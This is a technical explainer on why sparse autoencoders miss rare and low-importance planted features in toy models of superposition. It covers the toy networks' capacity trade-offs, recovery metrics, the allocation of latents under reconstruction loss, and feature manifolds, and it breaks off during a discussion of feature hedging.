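# Which planted features sparse dictionaries miss: rare and low-importance features in toy models

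## Background: planted features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. Much interpretability research assumes that a layer's activations are a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the layer's space that represents a property of the input, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog's snout, and is active on only a small share of inputs. A sparse dictionary is an estimate of those directions made from the activations alone. An algorithm, nearly always a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns a long list of candidate directions so that adding a few of them together approximates any given activation.

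Nobody has the true list of features for a real network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) give this as the reason it is hard to measure whether SAEs succeed, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Researchers can check whether a direction that an SAE found makes sense, but this doesn't reveal the features it missed. Without the true list, they can't tell whether the dictionary missed 5% of the features or 90%.

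Researchers test SAEs on artificial data. They choose a list of feature directions, called planted features, and decide how often and how strongly each one fires. They then mix these directions into artificial activations, train an SAE on them and compare its dictionary with the original list. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to check the scores that researchers rely on for SAEs trained on language models, because an SAE's true quality can be computed only when the true features are known.

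### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than two features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and loses the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of the samples, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

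Because the pentagon's directions overlap, one active feature also produces readings along the other four. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, and the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart, a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is on at strength 1 and the rest are off, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two negative readings. Adding a small negative bias before the ReLU removes the two unwanted positive ones as well, but it also lowers the active feature's reading. This method breaks down when several features are on together and their readings mix.

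How often that happens depends on how rare the features are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, in which two on-off features are stored in one dimension as opposites, so the activation is the first minus the second. A ReLU readout recovers both features correctly unless they fire at once and cancel. If each fires independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and always reads the other as zero. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Rarity therefore keeps the error from superposition low, but it is also a large part of what makes a feature hard for a dictionary to find.

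### Two ways to plant features

The simplest method is to write the activations down directly. The experimenter draws a random direction dᵢ of length one for every feature and then builds each sample x as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the feature's strength on that sample. An early test of this sort, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), planted twice as many features as dimensions. Somewhat to the researchers' own surprise, a plain SAE recovered them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that a ratio of about two makes the problem too easy, since the SAEs that researchers train on language models are often 32 or more times as wide as the layer. They planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Chanin and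 Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, went to 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. They also added correlations between features and hierarchies, in which a child feature ("golden retriever") can fire only when its parent ("dog") does.

The other method lets a network do the mixing. The experimenter plants a vector f of feature values, each one zero on most samples and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and trains a toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced to pass f through a narrow hidden layer x and rebuild it:

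x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error, averaged over samples:

Σᵢ ωᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

Column i of W is the direction the network assigns to feature i. The column's length is roughly 1 if the network represents the feature and roughly 0 if it doesn't. The experimenter then collects the hidden activations x and trains an SAE on them, as in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used 32 features, 8 hidden neurons and an SAE with 128 hidden units. Each feature's importance weight was a tenth smaller than the one before, so an error on the first feature added about 26 times as much to the loss as an equal error on the last.

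Directly summed activations contain every planted feature by construction, so any feature missing from the dictionary was missed because of the SAE and its training. With a toy network, a feature can be lost before the SAE is trained, because the network may leave that feature's column near zero. A fair score for the SAE then covers only the features the network represents, which is how Bal computes it.

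Shi and colleagues note that a recovery result holds for the generator that produced the data, and that applying it to a trained network requires assumptions nobody can fully check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their data consist of linear directions by design, which SAEs are meant to handle, so an architecture that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is good but not conclusive, since planted data can also be harder than real data in some respects. In SynthSAEBench, the average planted direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso liken to the crowding of a billion features in a small language model. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same figure is around 0.36. Some failures in a space that crowded may not occur in other settings.

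### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, normally much wider than the activation it takes in. An encoder computes the hidden values z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit is a latent. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and the columns together are the dictionary. Training minimises

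‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the total activation of the latents. Without a penalty of this kind, a wide SAE could copy its input using directions that match no feature. Researchers mostly want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a sample, low, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. For the planted data, L0 means the average number of planted features active at once.

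Newer designs mostly control sparsity in some other way:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values on each sample and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE makes that cut across a whole batch, which lets a busy sample use more latents than a quiet one while the average stays fixed.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent outputs zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.
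- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary (in SynthSAEBench the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents) to reconstruct the activation separately, which pushes common, general features towards the front.
- A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time, always taking the direction that best fits whatever the earlier picks left unexplained.

All of them keep the squared error on x.

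### Frequency, magnitude and importance

A planted feature can be minor because it has a low firing probability p, a low magnitude c, or a low importance weight ω. The firing probability is the share of samples on which the feature is active, and the magnitude is its strength when active. These can vary independently, so a rare feature can still be strong. The importance weight is part of the toy network's loss, not the data. It multiplies errors in that feature, as a stand-in for how much the feature matters to the network's task.

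An SAE trains only on the activations x. A feature's firing probability and magnitude affect x directly, since they determine how often and how far the activations move along the feature's direction. Its importance weight is not in the SAE's loss and affects x only by shaping W before the SAE is trained. Feature i contributes fᵢ times column i of W to the hidden layer, so a column of length zero removes the feature from the SAE's data, and a short column makes it look like a feature of low magnitude. Importance also affects which directions overlap. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, superposition begins with the less important features. But if two features have equally long columns and equal firing statistics, the SAE's loss does not favour the one that was more important to the network.

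The same problem occurs in language models. Shi and colleagues point out that squared error weights a direction by its variance in the activations, which can differ from its effect on what the model does. They cite a case study by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. After the first token, replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output. An SAE whose training also took the model's output into account had two latents there.

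The experiments differ in which feature properties they vary. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave every feature the same firing probability, and Bal did so throughout the SAE tests while varying importance. Korznikov and colleagues drew every feature's magnitude from the same distribution and, in one of their two settings, varied only the firing probability. In SynthSAEBench, firing frequency falls from the first feature to the last and average magnitude falls from 5.0 to 4.0, so the common features are also slightly stronger. Most of the evidence about low-importance features therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence about rare features, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

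Rare features matter so much because, in data resembling language, most features are probably rare. A long-tailed distribution of firing probabilities has a few common features and a great many uncommon ones. The usual model is Zipf's law, under which the firing probability of the feature at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Here are the firing probabilities when the most common feature fires on 40% of samples:

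| Rank of the feature | Firing probability, α = 1 | Firing probability, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0126 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |

With α = 1, the feature at rank 10,000 fires about 40 times in a million samples, and the top 100 of 10,000 features produce 53% of all firings. With α = 0.5, the top 100 produce only 9%, so "long-tailed" distributions can differ widely in difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use α = 0.5 and scale the firing probabilities to run from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Korznikov and colleagues spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale instead of using Zipf's law. Their probabilities run from about 0.06 down to about 0.000003, a 20,000-fold range, and half the features fire less than once in 2,000 samples.

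### When a feature counts as recovered

Researchers usually judge an SAE on real activations by its explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over samples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The formula contains no planted feature, so it cannot show whether the dictionary has found one.

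To test recovery, the experimenter computes each planted direction's cosine similarity with every decoder column and keeps the highest value. The feature counts as recovered if that value clears a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and Bal uses 0.9, about 26 degrees. The probability of a chance match also depends on the dimension, so the higher threshold is not necessarily the harder test. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, and a chance match at 0.8 practically never happens. In Bal's 8 dimensions, where a match with the opposite sign also counts, a dictionary of 128 random directions would recover any given feature at 0.9 about 11% of the time.

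Some studies report an average instead of a count. Conjecture averaged the best cosine over all planted features, so a dictionary that matches every feature at 0.6 scores the same as one that finds half the features exactly (1.0) and misses the rest (0.2). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different planted feature and average over the pairs. Their SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so the average leaves out 12,288 features. This is a reasonable way to grade the directions a dictionary contains, but it is little use for counting the ones it lacks. A matching direction also doesn't guarantee that a latent detects the feature. Bal found latents that never fired when a planted feature was present, even though their decoder columns closely matched it.

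Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on long-tailed data that explained about 71% of the variance but left most of the planted features unmatched, and the matches were concentrated among the most frequent features. Which planted features does a dictionary miss, and is the cause the network that stored them, the loss used to train the dictionary, or too few examples to learn from?

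## Low-importance features: what the network keeps and what the dictionary then finds

A dictionary may lack low-importance features because the toy network never encoded them, so it helps to check the network. In Bal's experiment, this explains most of the missing features. The network dropped the 10 least important of its 32 planted features, and the best SAE recovered all of the other 22.

### Benefit against interference

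Elhage and colleagues explain what a toy network keeps as a balance between two costs. Without the final ReLU, the training loss behaves like

Σᵢ ωᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ωⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is column i of W and ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out, and it reaches zero when every column has length 1. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows when columns overlap. The interference that feature i causes in feature j carries feature j's weight. Giving a column to a low-importance feature therefore lowers the loss only a little, while any overlap with an important feature costs a lot. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the most important ones until the dimensions run out.

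The ReLU and a negative bias remove much of this interference. Most of the rest comes from features that are active at the same time, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

The case of two features in one dimension shows how much importance matters. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance ω, and let each fire independently with probability p, at a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the cost is ω(p/3 − p²/4), the feature's variance times its weight. If it stores the two as opposites, both readings are too low by the smaller of the two strengths whenever both fire, which costs p²(1 + ω)/6 on average. Storing both is cheaper when

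ω > 2p / (4 − 5p)

The network keeps the second feature only if it has at least 67% of the first one's importance at p = 0.5, 13% at p = 0.2, and 2.7% at p = 0.05. Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcomes by training ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, and found sharp borders between them. As the extra feature's importance rises, the best column for it jumps from length zero to full length.

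### A budget of dimensions

By that rule, Bal's network should have kept every feature, because its features fire with probability 0.05 and the least important has 3.8% of the weight of the most important. But eight dimensions hold only eight opposite pairs, or 16 features, and any feature beyond those has to overlap with several others.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this crowding as a budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

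Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. Some features get a full dimension because added capacity keeps lowering the loss by more than that shared amount until they have one. Others get no capacity because even the first bit would lower the loss by less than that amount.

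Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a related network, which has squared activations and computes a weighted sum of squared features instead of rebuilding them. A feature's importance v is its weight in that sum. Its kurtosis k measures how much of its variation comes from rare, large values, so k rises as the feature gets rarer. The number of dimensions fixes a threshold τ, and then:

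- a feature with v above τ gets a whole dimension;
- a feature with v between 2τ/(k − 1) and τ shares;
- a feature with v below 2τ/(k − 1) gets nothing.

For strengths spread evenly around zero, k = 9/(5p). At p = 0.5 the network drops every feature below 77% of τ, and at p = 0.05 it drops every feature below 5.7% of τ. Once p reaches 0.6, there is no sharing. Sparsity lowers the cutoff but doesn't remove it, so a long enough list of ever less important features always has a tail that the network doesn't represent. The formula applies to the squared-activation network. Scherlis and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained ReLU networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues use, with a wide range of settings in which features get exactly half a dimension each.

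### Rare features also lose their place

Dropping a feature raises the loss by the feature's weight times its variance, which for a sparse feature is roughly proportional to ωp. Dropping a rarer feature therefore raises the loss less, even when all features are equally important. Elhage and colleagues tested this on the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, with p = 0.05 and equal weights. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's column went to zero.

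Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained much larger toy networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average sample. Although the features were statistically identical, narrow networks split them into two groups, one with columns near length zero and one with columns of ordinary length. Wider networks kept more features, and sufficiently wide ones kept all of them. Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, but the crosstalk from keeping it shrinks as the layer gets wider. With n features and E active on average, the width at which the network keeps every feature grows like E log(n/E), which is about 265 dimensions here, up to a constant factor.

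When Guo and colleagues let firing probabilities follow a power law, the networks kept the frequent features first and needed more width to keep the rare ones. Their main example uses an exponent of 0.2, so the most common of 10,000 features fires only about six times as often as the rarest. With the exponent of 0.5 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, it would fire a hundred times as often. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size under a more skewed distribution remains uncertain.

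Among the features these networks represent, a rarer feature has a slightly longer column than a common one but a smaller share of the dimensions. An SAE trained on such a layer would receive the rare features at full strength, but in directions that overlap more with those of other features.

### Telling a dropped feature from a crowded one

The number of represented features has to be calculated from the column lengths. Elhage and colleagues add up the squared lengths, since each represented feature contributes about 1 and each dropped one about 0. Guo and colleagues use (Σ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, which equals r when r columns have the same length and the rest are zero. When the lengths fall into two clear groups, as in Guo and colleagues' narrow networks, the choice of formula or cut-off hardly affects the count.

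Researchers also use another number, the feature dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is column i rescaled to length 1. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write it with ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ on top and unscaled columns below, which gives the same value and is also the capacity Cᵢ. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5.

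Bal warns that Dᵢ does not distinguish dropped features from kept ones, using the example of a column of length 10⁻⁶. The denominator includes the column's own squared length, so if no other column overlaps with it, the numerator and denominator are both 10⁻¹² and the score is 1, the same as for a feature with a full dimension to itself. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on there being no overlap. If just one column of length 1 has a cosine of 0.1 with the tiny column, the score falls to about 10⁻¹⁰. Scherlis and colleagues likewise note that capacity tends to zero as a column shrinks toward zero from almost any direction. A false score of 1 is therefore a risk in layers with spare dimensions, but in a layer as crowded as Bal's, dropped features would nearly always score close to 0.

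Low scores are harder to interpret in crowded layers. If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions equally, none can score above 0.1, however long its column is, and in 100 dimensions none can score above 0.01. A feature the network keeps can then score almost as low as one it drops. Adding up the scores doesn't give the number of features kept, because the total measures how many dimensions are in use and cannot exceed the number available. In a replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the total reached its ceiling of 5 in a five-dimensional network that represented 16 or 17 features, and its ceiling of 20 in networks that represented 41 to 46. Bereska and colleagues instead estimate the number of features from the entropy of an SAE's latents, a method they validated on toy networks with 20 features.

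Column lengths can also mislead if the experimenter stops training early. Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension and superposition has no advantage. After 1,500 training steps, 8% of features looked superposed at a sparsity of 0.95 (p = 0.05), and 82% did at a sparsity of 0.99 (p = 0.01). Training for 8,000 steps removed the effect. A feature that fires on 1% of samples gives the network a fifth as many examples per step as one that fires on 5%, so its column takes longer to settle. An experimenter who compared the two sparsities at 1,500 steps would have mistaken the effect of short training for evidence that rarity causes superposition.

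More important features are more likely to be represented, but near the cut-off the outcome also depends partly on chance, and longer training doesn't always fix this. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another, so for the pentagon they fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With 64 planted features and 8 neurons, the two networks in a pair had few represented features in common. The list of represented features should therefore come from the trained W, since the importance ranking alone doesn't determine it.

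### What the SAEs recovered

Bal's network dropped the features whose importance weight was below about a tenth of the largest. These 10 features are 31% of the features but carry only 7% of the total weight, so the network loses little by dropping them.

Bal then trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the hidden layer, at several levels of sparsity and with three random seeds. The published scores are shares of the 22 represented features. Here they are with the corresponding shares of all 32:

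| SAE | Features recovered, on average | Share of the 22 represented | Share of the 32 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, best (L0 of 4) | 22 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| L1, best (L0 of about 4) | 17 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| L1, worst | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| TopK, worst (L0 of 13) | 2.4 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Even with a perfect score in the third column, the dictionary lacks ten of the 32 planted features because the network did not keep them. A researcher who divided the number of recovered features by 32 would wrongly attribute the 31% miss rate to the TopK SAE.

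Any recovery result from a toy network therefore needs three counts: planted features, features the network represents, and features the SAE recovers. These counts separate the features the network fails to represent from those it represents but the SAE misses. For the L1 SAE at its best, 15 planted features are missing, of which the network fails to represent 10 and the SAE misses the other 5.

At an L0 of 4, the TopK SAE found the least important represented feature as reliably as the most important one, on every seed. This is consistent with the SAE's loss, which doesn't include importance. But the conditions were favorable, because all the features fired equally often and the SAE had 128 latents, nearly six for each feature it needed to find.

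Recovery fell for both types of SAE as L0 rose. With 22 represented features at p = 0.05, a sample has 1.1 of them active on average, and about a third of samples have none. An SAE that uses 13 latents on such samples probably spreads a single feature over many directions. The lowest scores are no better than the roughly 11% that a dictionary of random directions would reach. Poor recovery could not be detected from reconstruction error. At an L0 between about 9 and 13, the TopK SAE's error was roughly a tenth of the L1 SAE's, but both recovered few features.

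The result in the bottom row changed greatly when Bal, who worked alone and used one toy network, retrained the same SAEs with stricter control over the order of arithmetic operations. The SAE with an L0 of 4 again recovered all 22 features, but the one with an L0 of 13 recovered 18, up from an average of 2.4. Because its score can move from 0.11 to 0.82 between runs, the second SAE is poor evidence of how badly an SAE does when L0 is too high.

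Longon and colleagues provide some support from a different set-up. Their 64 features each fire with probability 0.1, the importance weights fall about ninefold from first to last, and a ReLU acts on the hidden layer itself. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents on networks of 8, 16 and 32 neurons. At every size, the latents tracked the planted feature values better than the raw neurons did, and Longon and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly recover what the network represents. The comparison averages over features, so the SAEs could still have missed a few.

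### Matched latents that never fire

Bal tested whether matched latents respond to their features by switching on one represented feature at a time over 500 samples and checking whether its latent fired. Bal also set the latent to zero and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. In the SAE with an L0 of 4, the typical drop was 169 times as large as that average change, so most of its matched latents did detect their features.

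Two of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature in the SAE with an L0 of 4, compared with 17 of 22 in the SAE with an L0 of 13. Bal's summary says the 17 features had passed the recovery test, but most can't have, because that SAE had only two or three matches above the 0.9 threshold. Bal identifies one of the 17 that did pass, at a cosine of 0.92. The rerun gives a fairer comparison because it counts only matches above the threshold. In the rerun, 3 of 18 never fired in the SAE with an L0 of 13, and again 2 of 22 in the SAE with an L0 of 4.

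The two silent matches in the better SAE had cosines above 0.999, and both come from the pairs of opposite features that toy networks often form. Features 1 and 8 (numbered from 0, most important first) point in almost exactly opposite directions in the network. One latent matched both because Bal's test ignores the sign of the cosine. It fired on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, since a ReLU latent can respond to only one side of its axis. Features 0 and 5 shared another latent in the same way. In both pairs the latent fired for the more important feature, though with only two pairs this could easily be chance.

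Bal concludes that a better SAE would not remove the problem, because it would only learn the shared axis more precisely. That may be too pessimistic. A latent's value can't be negative, so the latent for feature 1 can't help rebuild feature 8, and the SAE must rebuild feature 8 through other latents or not at all. Bal's matching keeps only the highest cosine, ignoring sign, so it would pass over a working latent that pointed the right way at 0.99 in favour of one that pointed the wrong way at 0.9997 and did not fire for the feature. Including the sign would show whether another latent rebuilds feature 8. If no other latents rebuild the features missed in this way, the SAE with an L0 of 4 has detectors for 20 of the 32 planted features.

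## How reconstruction error favours frequent and strong features

In Bal's experiment, all features fired equally often and the SAE had more latents than it needed. When frequencies differ and latents are scarce, minimising squared error gives rare and weak features the lowest priority.

### What one latent is worth

Suppose the activations are sums of planted features, and feature i, with direction dᵢ and strength cᵢ, is perpendicular to the rest. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction lacks the piece cᵢdᵢ whenever the feature fires, which adds cᵢ² to the squared error on that sample. A latent that points along dᵢ and fires at strength cᵢ removes this error. The feature fires on a share pᵢ of samples, so the latent lowers the average error by

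vᵢ = pᵢ E[cᵢ²]

where E is the average over the samples on which the feature fires.

Reconstruction error depends on the square of a feature's magnitude, so a feature twice as strong as another can fire a quarter as often and affect the error equally. In planted data, though, frequencies usually vary far more than magnitudes. In SynthSAEBench, the difference in average magnitude changes a feature's effect on the error by a factor of about 1.6, while the most common feature fires 800 times as often as the rarest.

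The formula slightly overstates the value of common features, because the SAE's decoder bias can cover part of a missing one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent, perpendicular features of strength 1, which fired with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2. The latent matched the more common feature, and the bias added 0.2 of the other to every reconstruction. This constant addition reduces the error on a missing feature from p to p(1 − p), here from 0.2 to 0.16. For a feature with p = 0.001, the error barely changes.

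A new latent reduces error less when an existing latent overlaps with the feature. If an existing latent has a cosine of 0.5 with dᵢ, it can already remove a quarter of the feature's error, leaving only three quarters for the new latent to remove.

If an SAE has N latents, fewer than the number of features, and uses one latent per feature, its reconstruction error is lowest when it represents the N features with the largest values. When all features are equally strong, these are the N most common (unless some fire on more than half the samples, in which case the bias already reconstructs much of their contribution). Such a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. If the 10,000 features of the earlier Zipf example are equally strong and independent, then with α = 1 a dictionary of the 1,000 most common could explain about 75% of the variance while missing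 90% of the features. With α = 0.5, it would explain only about 30%.

But a shortage of latents can't fully explain why SAEs miss rare features. On long-tailed data, every SAE design that Korznikov and colleagues tested captured only the most frequent features, even with as many latents as planted features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that an isolated feature's decoder gradient is proportional to its firing probability, so slow training may be part of the reason. An SAE can also sometimes lower its loss more by using a latent for something other than a rare feature.

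### Refining a common feature or adding a rare one

Suppose every feature fires at strength 1. A latent for a feature with p = 0.1 can remove up to 0.1 of expected reconstruction error, and a latent for a feature with p = 0.001 can remove up to 0.001. Suppose also that the SAE already has a latent for the common feature and has one to spare. If the spare latent can remove another 2% of the common feature's original error, it reduces the total by 0.002, twice the most it could remove by representing the rare feature.

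This requires the first latent to have left at least 2% of the error. If the common feature always points in the same direction, a latent that matches it leaves no error. But suppose half of its firings point one way and half point another, 16 degrees apart. A single latent halfway between them leaves about 2% of the squared length unexplained, and giving each direction its own latent removes that error. The dictionary then has two latents with a cosine of 0.96 to each other and none for the rare feature.

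The SAE gains more from refining the common feature than from learning the rare one whenever the fraction of error removed by refining is larger than the ratio of the rare feature's value to the common feature's. In this example the ratio is 1%. For the least and most common features in Korznikov and colleagues' work, it is about 1 in 20,000, so even a tiny improvement on the most common feature would be worth more than learning the rarest one.

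Feature splitting is the replacement of one general latent by several specific ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an example from a language model in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The paper argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies like this one.

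Added latents also represent new features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled an SAE's dictionary, a third of the latents in the larger one represented novel concepts. If the dictionary grows from 1,000 latents to 2,000 and keeps its old concepts, a third of the total is about 667 latents, so about two thirds of the added latents represent new concepts and the rest represent concepts the smaller SAE already had.

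Latents in a wider dictionary can fire less often either because the added latents found rarer features or because they split common ones. Splitting can turn a feature that fires on 10% of samples into two latents that fire on 5% each. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, includes a series that widens from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000. The typical latent fires less often in the wider SAEs, but firing rates alone don't show which explanation is right. *Gemma Scope* also suggests that the sparsity penalty may favour latents for frequent combinations of known features over latents for new features.

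### Sharing out a fixed number of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this competition as an allocation problem. They assume that each feature occupies its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and that each latent fires for only one feature and points within that feature's subspace. The SAE's average loss is then a sum of separate terms:

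Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here nᵢ is the number of latents that represent feature i, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the feature fires, including both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap and that a latent doesn't always represent just one feature.

In the simplest case, every feature has one direction and fires at strength 1. When a feature fires, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, and more latents for the same feature don't reduce it further. If feature i fires with probability pᵢ, giving it a latent therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best SAE of width N covers the N most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with Templeton and colleagues' (2024) finding that SAEs trained on a language model learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

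The outcome can change when features have more than one dimension. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a feature manifold. An SAE can cover a circle with many latents, each of which fires on a short arc, and the loss may keep falling slowly as it adds more. Michaud and colleagues model the loss with n latents as L(n) = n^(−β). When β is small, the loss falls slowly and the SAE can keep adding latents to the feature for a long time.

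In the best allocation, one more latent would lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it went. This gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, a feature that fires 100 times as often as another gets 10 times as many latents. With β = 0.1, it gets about 66 times as many.

Whether rare features get latents depends on how β compares with how steeply the feature frequencies fall. Let pᵢ be proportional to 1/i^(1+a), so that a is the Zipf exponent α minus 1. If a is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If a is larger than β, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+a)), and the number of features covered per latent falls towards zero. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only 5.4 times as many features.

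A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, gave every other feature a single direction and set a = 0.5. When β was much smaller than a, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all represented the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimated β by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature fired at different strengths, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider the second case more realistic and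 say it is probably the strongest argument against the problem. Two latents per dimension are also enough to reconstruct a hollow sphere exactly, so any gain from using thousands comes from the sparsity penalty, not the squared error.

Michaud and colleagues' estimate of a also looks too high. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the latents' firing rates fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they translate into values of a from about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the exponent as −(1 + a), so a would be between about −0.43 and −0.26. A negative a is below any positive β, which would put these SAEs in the safe regime. SynthSAEBench would be there too, since its exponent of 0.5 makes a equal to −0.5. The evidence from Gemma Scope is weak either way, because splitting and tiling change how often latents fire, and the features' own frequencies may fall more steeply.

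More direct evidence is mixed. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many of them would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. But in a vision model, a meaningful fraction of latents had near-copies, though these could be plain duplicates rather than latents covering a manifold.

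Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined five types of SAE trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs spread manifolds such as years, colours and days of the week over more latents than the manifolds' dimensions required. For years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit and others that tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure whether rare features went missing as a result. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that, across 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, the geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly error fell as the SAEs got wider, but error alone can't show which features the added latents found.

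### What happens to a feature without a latent

Part of a missing feature may remain as reconstruction error. The rest can end up in the latents of other features, an effect Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They showed it with the same single-latent SAE by varying how often a feature B fires when a more prominent feature A is on or off. Feature A fired with probability 0.25, and both features had strength 1.

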